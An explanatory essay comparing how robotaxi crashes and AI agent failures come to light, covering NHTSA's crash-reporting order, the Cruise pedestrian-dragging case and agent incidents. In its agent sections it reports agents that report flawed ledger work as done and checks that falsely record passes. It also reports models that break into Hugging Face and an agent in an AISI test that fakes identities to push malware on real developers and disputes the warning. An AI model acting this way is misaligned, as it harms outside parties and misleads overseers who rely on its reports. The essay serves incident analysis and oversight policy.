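# Observable robotaxi crashes and the diffuse, delayed harms of AI agents

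## How failures become lessons, on the road and in software

A robotaxi is a taxi driven entirely by an automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software. ADS covers levels 3 to 5 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering standards body. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files, sending payments or running code, with limited human approval of each step. Robotaxis and agents both sometimes cause harm, and people can prevent a repeat only if they learn that the harm happened and what caused it. This is usually much easier with a robotaxi than with an agent.

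In December 2025 a Hyundai Ioniq 5 running the automated driving system of Avride, a small robotaxi company, hit the door of a parked truck in Dallas with a human operator in the driver's seat. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) reported that someone suffered a minor injury. Companies must report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety, investigates defects and oversees recalls. By May 2026 NHTSA had opened an investigation into Avride's software.

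Suppose a company asks an agent to split its ledger into files by expense type, and later to merge them. The agent returns a tidy file in which a few amounts are wrong and one payment is missing, and reports that the job is done. The totals look plausible, and nobody compares the new file with the old one. If an accountant finds the discrepancy at the year-end audit, several people and programs will have edited the ledger by then.

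The ledger case is invented, but researchers have given language models the same task. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) included the real ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, among many test documents. Across their tests, the models' errors were few, severe and easy to miss. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to keep a record of shared expenses from a conversation. It left out some transactions, entered others twice, and recorded a payment for a sandwich that nobody had mentioned. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both experiments, though accounting is still hard for them. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that the best agent met 56.4% of the criteria that professional accountants had set. Both companies have a commercial interest in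 the subject. Some models in the test spotted a discrepancy early and then contradicted their own finding in the final journal entry.

### From event to checked remedy

Here, an incident is an event in which a system caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) likewise counts only events that led to harm, directly or indirectly, as agent incidents. It uses the OECD's term "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

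Safety researchers treat learning from incidents as a sequence of steps. In Margaryan, Littlejohn and Stanton's version, someone reports an incident, investigators look for its causes and recommend changes, and the organization then circulates the general lessons. Somebody also has to notice the incident before anyone can report it, and somebody has to check afterwards that the remedy worked. Most of the research literature is about the investigation, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety. But learning often fails at other steps. ESREDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) lists under-reporting, weak follow-up on recommendations and a failure to evaluate whether actions worked among the symptoms of an organization that does not learn.

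Avride's crashes show the chain working, with public dates for most of it. The company reported them under the Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of automated vehicles (Espeland, 2026, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation on May 6, counts 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Agency staff had already watched video of each one and seen cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped ones, and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. Avride's later filing puts the number of incidents at 21.

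On June 26, NHTSA asked Avride for more information. Avride re-examined the crashes along with its records of near misses and disengagements, when the software stops driving and a human takes over. It replied on August 7, and on August 19 it filed a recall of 223 units, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). NHTSA's acknowledgment, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), requires eight quarterly status reports and then three annual ones.

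Avride's main fix, however, came before the investigation. The company concluded in August that software updates it had released between January 5 and March 26 had already fixed the lane-change fault. The last of them had reached every car by April 27, nine days before the investigation opened. The formal process added a public description of the defect, a count of the affected units, a further update that warns the human operator of a likely collision, and a duty to keep reporting.

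Status reports can show how far a remedy has spread through a fleet, but they are weaker evidence that it works. To judge that, the regulator has to see whether crashes of the same kind stop, and an absence of crash reports is evidence of this only if a crash would have led to a report. That is a fairly safe assumption on the road, but not with the ledger, where the event happens and nobody notices, so no report follows.

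### Four properties that make a harm easy to learn from

How far an incident gets along the chain depends heavily on the kind of harm. Learning is easiest when the harm is perceptible to outsiders, follows its cause immediately, falls on an identifiable victim, and can be attributed to the system responsible.

When a robotaxi dents a truck door, people outside the company can see the damage, so the company is not the only judge of whether anything happened. Outsiders can't see that an AI agent has wrongly altered a ledger, and often insiders can't either. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of failures in one personal-assistant agent system, defines a silent failure as one during which no error signal reaches a person in a form they can act on. Such failures seem to be common. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of how AI systems fail without setting off alarms, reports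 that 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents triggered no monitoring alert. People discovered those 19 through audits, manual reviews or user complaints.

A failure can involve two delays. The first is the time between the cause and the harm. A car that brakes too late hits something a second later, whereas an agent that writes a security hole into a program may do no damage until an attacker finds the hole, perhaps a year later. The second, the detection delay, is the time between the harm and when someone able to act on it learns of it. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). In the system that Wu studied, 67 automated checks ran no code but recorded a pass every time for months, until a deliberate attempt to make a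 new check fail exposed the fault.

The child in Santa Monica also illustrates the third property. An injured person, or the owner of a damaged truck, has a reason to complain and somebody to complain to. Diffuse harm is spread over many people or records in amounts too small for anyone to notice or pursue. If a billing agent overcharges 100,000 customers by 40 cents each, the total is $40,000, but hardly any customer has reason to check the bill, let alone call a lawyer. If one customer lost the whole sum, the company would hear about it within days.

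Attribution means tracing a harm to the system, version and action that caused it. Avride's recall does this by naming the fault, the production dates of the affected software and the releases that corrected it. Harm caused by an AI agent can be harder to trace. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 outage in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which was supposed to fix a bug, took one of the company's cloud services offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service noticed, but they had never used the agent, and an outage looks much the same whether a person or an agent causes it. Only someone with access to Amazon's internal records could connect the outage to Kiro. Even when the public learns that an agent was responsible, the reason may stay hidden. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident data usually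 leave out the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and its browser history.

Robotaxi failures tend to have more of the four properties than agent failures do, with plenty of exceptions on both sides. Agents have deleted several databases, and anyone who tries to use a deleted database finds out within minutes. A robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone leaves no damage, no victim and no insurance claim, although Jones reports that federal investigators have been looking into Waymo's maneuvers near school buses. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars had driven into work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Regulators can evidently act on dangerous conduct as well as on crashes, provided that somebody sees the conduct or a camera records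 it.

### What learning from incidents assumes

Aviation is the usual model for incident-driven learning, in which an industry improves by collecting and studying its failures. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early on the approach to Washington Dulles airport and flew into a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Investigators blamed confusing air traffic terminology and an approach chart that showed the altitude limits poorly. They also discovered, NASA recounts, that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same fate on the same approach six weeks earlier. According to the NASA account quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, the United pilots realized this after landing and told their company, which warned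 its other pilots, but there was no way to pass the warning to TWA. The United States responded by creating a national Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. It received 1,357 reports in the third quarter of 1977 alone, by NASA's count. The theory behind such systems, set out in Cooke's *Learning from Incidents* (2003), is that reporting more incidents leads to continuous improvement, which makes later incidents less severe and disasters less likely.

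The theory tacitly assumes that harms become known soon enough, and often enough, to correct the system. Aviation meets this condition so well that the assumption is easy to overlook. An airliner crashing into a mountain is obvious, and even the United crew's near miss, which caused no damage, came to light the same day because the pilots worked out what had nearly happened. Other fields meet the condition less well. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports had left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare.

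"Often enough" is a question of detection probability, the share of harms that people ever notice and trace to the system that caused them. It determines what a count of known incidents is worth. Safety analysts normally divide such a count by exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, to get a rate. For robotaxis the usual measure of exposure is miles driven. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, puts Waymo's driverless driving at about 6 million miles a week in late November 2026. For agents the equivalent would be the number of actions taken, such as files edited or payments sent. But exposure alone does not give the true rate, because on average

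known harms = exposure × true rate of harm × detection probability.

Suppose that ten harms come to light over a given amount of exposure. About 20 occurred if the detection probability is one half, and about 1,000 if it is one in a hundred. A fall in known harms may therefore mean that a system has become safer or only that its failures have become harder to detect.

Whether a failure is found soon enough depends on how much the system does before anyone corrects it. An agent that makes the same mistake in a daily task will make it 60 times in 60 days, and other people may come to rely on the results. In the 22 incidents that Wu documented, the failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and finding them typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them. These figures come from a single system with one human operator, so they are weak evidence of how long agent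 failures stay hidden elsewhere. They also necessarily exclude any failure that was still undetected when the study ended. *Evaluation Blindness* has the same limitation, because all 36 of its incidents had been found. Both samples therefore probably miss the longest delays.

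## Who sees a robotaxi fail: bystanders, cameras and first responders

Robotaxis drive on public roads, where other drivers, pedestrians and passengers can see them fail. Passengers can film with their phones, many private cars have dashcams, and fixed cameras on shops and homes cover the street. Police officers and fire crews also encounter robotaxis at crash scenes and road closures. None of these people need the operator's permission to report what they saw.

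Witnesses' accounts can reach a regulator directly, for instance when a fire department complains about a blocked fire engine. A passenger is more likely to post a clip online. Journalists find the clip and ask the regulator about it, and the regulator asks the manufacturer for its records. (A media report can also count as legal notice to the company that a crash has happened.) The clip shows that something went wrong, but the regulator usually needs the company's data to find out why.

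### Tesla's launch in Austin

This took about a day when Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on June 22, 2025. The company started with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) collects some of the footage. In a launch-day clip that a critic of the company posted the next morning, a car signals left in a turn lane, abandons the turn about halfway through and drives into an oncoming lane. Another clip comes from a Tesla enthusiast's first ride.

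By June 23, TechCrunch and CNBC were reporting that NHTSA had noticed the clips. The agency told the press that it was aware of "the referenced incidents" and was in contact with the manufacturer to gather more information. No crash had prompted the inquiry. NHTSA also noted that it does not approve new vehicle technologies in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards, so oversight depends heavily on someone noticing the defects.

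Austin was close to a best case for outside observation, because the public had waited years for the service and some of the first passengers had come to film it. Techdirt is openly hostile to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and critics of the company chose which clips to circulate. The footage is real, but a selection of bad moments, skewed further by what goes viral, can't show how often the cars made mistakes.

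### The Cruise crash

Viewers of the Austin clips could see for themselves what the car had done wrong. A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, is a harder test of how much outside witnesses can show, because the operator held the best record of it.

That evening, near Market and Fifth streets, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against a red light and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. Local News Matters (2024) reports that the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car ran over the woman and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect her under the car, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She suffered severe injuries.

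Outsiders could see that a robotaxi had run over a pedestrian, but they had more trouble working out the order of events. Early media reports wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and Cruise's leaders became preoccupied with correcting them. The company showed journalists a video that stopped just before its car hit the woman. The video made clear that Cruise had not started the crash, but it left out the dragging, which Cruise's software caused.

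Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish who had told officials what. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise's leadership knew about the dragging by the morning of October 3, and more than 100 employees knew before that day's meetings with officials. Staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole sequence and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. According to Gizmodo, the internet connection failed in several meetings, and staff stayed silent when the picture froze.

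The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* gives further details of what NHTSA received. Different audiences started with very different information:

| Audience | What Cruise first provided |
|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without connection problems, and a discussion of the dragging |
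| NHTSA | A video call in which the dragging did not play, then a written report that omitted it and a copy of the full video, all on October 3 |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video on October 3, but investigators could not establish which version |
| California Public Utilities Commission | An offer to show the full video, which Cruise employees say the agency declined |
| Journalists | A video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman |

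NHTSA's rules required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of the reports it filed after one day and after ten days. It disclosed the dragging in an updated report the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. For most of the weeks before that update, NHTSA had a video that contradicted the written reports.

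The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Twenty-two days after the crash, on October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in California. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 cars for a software update, Newsday reported. Large layoffs followed. Under a consent order with NHTSA, the company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and amended four earlier crash reports to add missing details about the automated driving system. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperate, run a compliance program and report annually.

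Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators, so its account of the meetings relies mainly on the company's documents and staff. It concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging by playing the video. But proof of the omissions from the written reports does not depend on anyone's memory of a call, and Cruise admitted to those omissions in the criminal case.

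Nobody could have hidden a crash in front of witnesses in the middle of San Francisco, with a badly injured woman under the car, and regulators knew within a day that there was a record to ask for. However, the witnesses did not give regulators a reliable account of the car's second movement, which exposed a fault in the software. Having more than one agency involved helped, because the DMV alone might have taken much longer to learn about the dragging.

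The company's record had gaps too. Fortune (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel's investigators never worked out exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. This team helps driverless cars from a distance, so a pedestrian who watches a robotaxi hesitate at a junction can't tell whether the software or a person is deciding what to do. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated the practice, found the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on human operators and asked NHTSA to open its own investigation.

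### Harm without a crash

Public employees are some of the most useful witnesses. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of robotaxis interfering with police and other first responders over the previous several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", called the problem a functional insufficiency, and told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions.

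A robotaxi can fail visibly without a collision. If it holds up an ambulance for two minutes, its passenger may not mind the wait, and the patient may be worse off but probably never learns why the ambulance was late. The paramedics know immediately. They are trained to work at such scenes and know how an ordinary driver would have behaved, and their department has a reason to complain if it keeps happening.

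Morrison did not explain how NHTSA had learned of the events, but it is fairly safe to infer that emergency crews were an important source. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) notes that he also named no companies or specific incidents, and mentions one possible example, a Waymo car in Dallas that local media reported as a partial obstruction in late May. Without a count of incidents or a measure of exposure, outsiders can't judge whether robotaxis obstruct crews more often than human drivers do, or check later whether the letter made any difference. The letter does show that first responders' difficulties can reach a federal agency and change its priorities before they result in a crash.

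### What this channel misses

Bystanders see only the failures that happen near them. If a robotaxi runs a red light on an empty street at four in the morning, its own cameras and sensors probably make the only record. Bystanders closely watch very little of a large fleet's driving.

Near misses are easy to overlook, even on a busy street. A cyclist who brakes to avoid a robotaxi may ride on without knowing that the car never detected the bicycle. From the outside, this looks much the same as a car detecting the bicycle but miscalculating the gap. Engineers would fix the two faults differently, and would need the car's data to tell which one occurred.

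Coverage also varies by place and over time, so fewer videos don't necessarily mean better driving. Austin's first passengers filmed their rides because the service was new. Passengers in a city where robotaxis have run for two years are less likely to film, and a smaller city may have fewer reporters to follow up a clip.

Some errors look like ordinary driving. People recognize a car in the oncoming lane as an error, but human drivers often change lanes slightly late or pause for a long time at a green light. A witness may also not know the relevant rule, as with some illegal maneuvers around school buses. Each witness sees only one such event, though several together might form a pattern that would worry a safety engineer.

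Operators can fill many of these gaps because robotaxis record their surroundings as they drive. Even when outsiders miss an event, there is often a recording that a regulator could request if it had some reason to.

### Who could be an agent's bystander?

Some of an AI agent's actions reach people outside the organization that runs it, even though the agent doesn't operate on a public street as a robotaxi does. These people can serve as bystanders if they can tell that something is wrong and know whom to inform. How well this works depends on who they are.

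A counterparty, such as a supplier whom a company's agent pays, will probably complain within weeks if it receives too little, but may keep quiet if it receives too much. A customer can check their own booking or bill but can't see other customers' bills, and so may mistake a systematic error for a one-off. The maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which proposed changes to accept into software that anyone can use, is better placed than either to catch an agent's mistakes. Maintainers expect to find mistakes, and they review proposals in public, where other people can read the code and object.

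A counterparty with a security team can even notice an AI agent's harmful actions before the operator does. During a test of their abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the activity, according to the newsletter Cybersecurity News Digester. OpenAI did not notice for a week, well after the threat was over, according to unnamed sources in a story that iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried.

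A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows what a maintainer and other strangers can do. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI ran agents on security exercises in simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the setup differed from ordinary public use. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own analysis found the model had affected real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs.

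In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project unrelated to the test and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, a GitHub user publicly identified the code as malware. A member of the public, perhaps the same person, had become suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. The maintainer refused the change.

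AISI found out on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious proposal, and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The outsiders had probably recognized the danger first. AISI's timeline, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, covers 34.5 hours and includes the public warning, which the agent was still active to dispute. AISI acknowledged that general network monitoring had caught the activity after the fact, and that monitoring designed to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

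AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so by the definition used here this was a near miss. It warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. Bystanders were also unusually well placed to spot the problem, because the proposal was public, somebody had to approve it before it took effect, and the people looking at it could read code. Outsiders have no similar chance to notice when an agent alters a private ledger, unless the change later affects a payment or document they receive.

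A person who sees a robotaxi misbehave can often read the company's name on the door. The strangers on GitHub were dealing with invented people, and could reject the code without learning which model had written it or who was running the model. The agent had also used a false identity to vouch for its own work, so the maintainer had to judge which apparent bystanders were real. AISI used its own records to connect the code to the model and its operator. It informed GitHub and the affected users, and published its findings on August 4.

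Other intrusions were discovered without any such warning. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, the earliest from April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Anthropic disclosed them on July 30. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner. AISI has begun scanning about 40,000 of its past evaluation samples for similar behavior that nobody noticed at the time.

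## How mandatory crash reporting works

Bystanders report only what they happen to see, so since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. Manufacturers already filed early warning reports, but only quarterly, and the reports did not show which cars had automated driving. A manufacturer could leave out even a fatal crash unless someone had alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, and a robotaxi operator that made no vehicles did not have to report.

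The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash if it happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States, an automated system was engaged at the time or shortly before, the company has notice of it, and the consequences were serious enough. Which crashes qualify depends largely on how the order defines these terms.

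### Who reports, and what counts

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with it. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm. Private owners and independent dealers do not have to report. If several named companies share responsibility for a car, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

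Besides automated driving systems, the order covers Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed at the same time but needs an attentive driver throughout. Millions of private cars have it. The order names comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot. NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

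A crash is any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can be involved without touching anything, for example if it cuts in front of another car, that car hits a wall, and somebody alleges that the robotaxi's driving contributed. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's notice about renewing the order, explains that the agency wanted a broad, objective definition that would spare companies judgment calls.

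The system counts as engaged if it was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. An attempt to switch it on also counts, even if it failed to engage. Without this rule, if the software switched off two seconds before an impact, the company could avoid reporting the crash and the human driver could be blamed for it. The drawback is that the data mix crashes caused by software with crashes caused by people who had just taken over. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes one Tesla filing about a remote-operator collision. In a letter to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, asked the agency to record which level of automation was in use immediately before impact (IIHS, 2026).

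Notice means information from any source and in any form, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. A claim counts as notice even if the company doesn't believe it or hasn't checked it. NHTSA wants to hear about crashes while the evidence is fresh, and argues that waiting for verification would delay the reports.

### Deadlines, penalties and confidentiality

A company must report a serious crash within five calendar days of receiving notice of it. A crash is serious if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deploys. For automated driving systems, a crash is also serious if any vehicle has to be towed. Until 2025, companies had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and collisions with vulnerable road users. NHTSA dropped that deadline because it forced companies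 to keep staff on call over weekends and holidays, and the agency often didn't follow up until several days later anyway.

Companies must report a lesser crash involving an automated driving system by the 15th of the month after they receive notice of it, if the expected property damage is above $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report the crash if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. The exempt crashes are therefore mainly small bumps in which somebody else hit the robotaxi. Makers of Level 2 systems don't have to report lesser crashes.

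A company that learns something materially new about a serious crash must update its report by the 15th of the following month, but it has no duty to seek further details. Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. Cruise paid $1.5 million over reports that left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

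NHTSA publishes the reports in monthly batches. Companies may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA sees the full reports but withholds those parts from the public until its chief counsel rules on the request.

### An example

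Suppose that on Friday, October 30, 2026, a robotaxi stops halfway through a lane change on a city street. The human operator on board takes the wheel and waits for a gap. Ten seconds later, a woman driving up behind the robotaxi swerves too late and scrapes a parked van. The robotaxi doesn't touch either vehicle, and its operator drives on without noticing the crash.

On November 4 the robotaxi company gets notice of the crash when an employee sees a local news item in which the woman blames the robotaxi. Her car hit property and she alleges that the robotaxi contributed, so the robotaxi counts as involved in a crash. Its software was driving within the 30 seconds before impact, although a human was driving when the car hit. The repairs will cost about $3,000, both vehicles can still be driven, and the news item mentions no injuries. The report is due on December 15, 46 days after the crash.

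On November 12 the woman's lawyer writes that an ambulance took her to hospital on the evening of the crash. The company doubts this, but the allegation alone makes the crash count as serious, and the deadline moves forward to November 17. The public will eventually be able to see the month of the crash, October 2026, but not the day, and any part of the narrative that isn't redacted.

The company would not have to report the crash if the damage were $800 and no one alleged an injury, because another vehicle was involved and the robotaxi hit neither that vehicle nor the van. If the woman had braked in time, there would have been no crash to report, even though the robotaxi would have made the same mistake.

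### What the order leaves out

In 2026 NHTSA declined to require companies to report near misses, saying this would add to their workload. Companies also don't have to report when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. NHTSA can investigate such events, but it has to hear about them some other way.

The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyzed 1,493 unique crashes in which an automated driving system had been engaged within the 30-second window, but nobody can turn that number into a rate without a measure of exposure. IIHS has asked for monthly mileage by location. NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning mechanism that was never meant to support scorecards, and that the agency can request mileage during an investigation.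 That answer is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether robotaxis are getting safer.

The counts also need a lot of cleaning. In its study of highly automated vehicles, IIHS discarded 25% of the unique records because the event had not happened on a public road, a person had been driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remainder as less severe than the crashes that human drivers typically report to police. That left about one record in six to compare with human drivers.

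Redaction makes the remaining records harder to interpret. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an ongoing investigation had identified three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance systems were reported as engaged. They questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. IIHS wants NHTSA to stop companies from redacting whole narratives, and sees no reason to redact road names, which other crash databases include. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely if ever be confidential. NHTSA says that federal law limits what it can release.

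The biggest gap in driver-assistance reporting is crashes that manufacturers never learn about. A robotaxi company monitors its fleet, but most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and many send little or no crash data to the manufacturer. If the owner doesn't contact the manufacturer, or doesn't mention that the system was on, the manufacturer may have nothing to report. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars send back more data can report more crashes than a rival just because it learns about more of them.

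Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when National Transportation Safety Board investigators contacted the company. The board found that Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed its data-collection programs to transmit crash data.

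### The argument over renewal

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) alleged that many companies had "drastically underreported" crashes. It also objected that the 2025 amendment no longer required reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. The statement does not quantify the under-reporting, and the Ford cases show late discovery rather than concealment. But if a manufacturer can take a month to hear about a death, it probably never hears about many crashes that only set off an air bag.

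To remedy this, the organization proposed in 2026 that any manufacturer with the technical ability to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance be required to identify and report crashes. NHTSA responded to criticism of the notice rule by pointing out that notice already includes information from any source. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a manufacturer that receives no information has no notice under even the broadest definition.

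The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, exclude minor damage, allow five business days for reporting instead of five calendar days, and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in a United Nations regulation. A five-second window would exclude the hypothetical crash with the parked van, because the operator took control ten seconds before the impact.

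The Alliance's best argument is about workload. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year and allows two hours for each, or about $2.4 million in labor across the industry. But manufacturers have to check every crash they hear about to find the reportable ones. Under the older early warning rules, the Alliance counted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022, though many of the vehicles involved had no driver assistance. Level 2 steering was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025, so the number of crashes to check will grow. The Alliance also complains that crash counts without mileage are of little use for analysis, but it did not request mileage reporting.

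These comments were submitted because NHTSA's approval to collect the reports was up for renewal. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information like this, and the last approval, from March 2023, was for three years. NHTSA received 14 comments, four from one person, and most supported an extension. On May 26, 2026, it announced that it would keep the order unchanged and ask for three more years, the longest period that federal regulations allow OMB to approve. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question of how long the window should be, among other things.

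### The same order for an AI agent

An order for AI agents could copy some of these clauses almost word for word, but others depend on facts about cars and roads. A close translation might look like this:

| Clause | Robotaxi | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Named manufacturers, suppliers and operators | Named model developers, agent builders and large business users |
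| Crash | Physical impact with alleged damage or injury | A change to a file, account or system that someone alleges was wrong or unauthorized |
| Engagement | System on within 30 seconds of the crash | An agent made the change or contributed to it, however long ago |
| Place | Publicly accessible road | Any live system, as opposed to a test copy |
| Notice | Information from any source, verified or not | The same |
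| Severity | Death, hospital, air bag, tow, or $1,000 of damage | Injury, lost data, an outage, or the total loss from a single fault |
| Deadline | Five days, or the 15th of the next month | The same, with a duty to keep logs |
| Confidentiality | Three fields at most | Probably most of the report |

Listing the companies is relatively easy, since the road order already deals with layers of suppliers. The list would still miss an agent that someone runs on their own computer with a freely downloadable model. The model's developer may know as little about that agent as a carmaker does about a car with no data link.

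AI agents have no real counterpart to physical impact. A car is supposed to touch only the road, so any other contact signals that something has gone wrong, and a stranger can recognize it without knowing where the car was going. An agent that edits files is supposed to change them, so a wrong edit can look just like a right one in the logs, and telling them apart requires knowing what the user wanted. A few actions come closer to an impact, such as deleting a live database, paying an account that is not on an approved list, or using a password that nobody gave the agent. An order could list these actions and require a report of each one, whether or not anybody alleges harm. But the list would miss most bookkeeping errors, and it would certainly miss a payment that the agent failed to enter, because an omission leaves no action in the log.

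The 30-second window has no counterpart for AI agents either. It works on the road because a driving error usually causes a crash within seconds. With agents, a 30-second window would exclude nearly all the harm from security holes, while a year-long one would include almost everything in an office where agents edit files every day. A better test for software is whether an agent wrote or changed the file or an earlier version of it. To apply that test, a company has to record which edits came from which version of which agent, and keep the record for as long as a harm might take to appear. One part of the engagement rule does carry over. A company must still report a crash if an operator grabbed the wheel ten seconds before it, and should still have to report a harm if an employee clicked "approve" on the agent's change.

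The public road clause limits the order to places where strangers are at risk. In AISI's tests of July 2026, the simulated networks were something like a test track, and the live internet the agents reached was like a public road. A company's ledger is more like a private yard. A similar order for AI agents that covered only shared systems, such as email, payment networks and open-source projects, would miss damage to the ledger and most other harm that an agent does to its own user.

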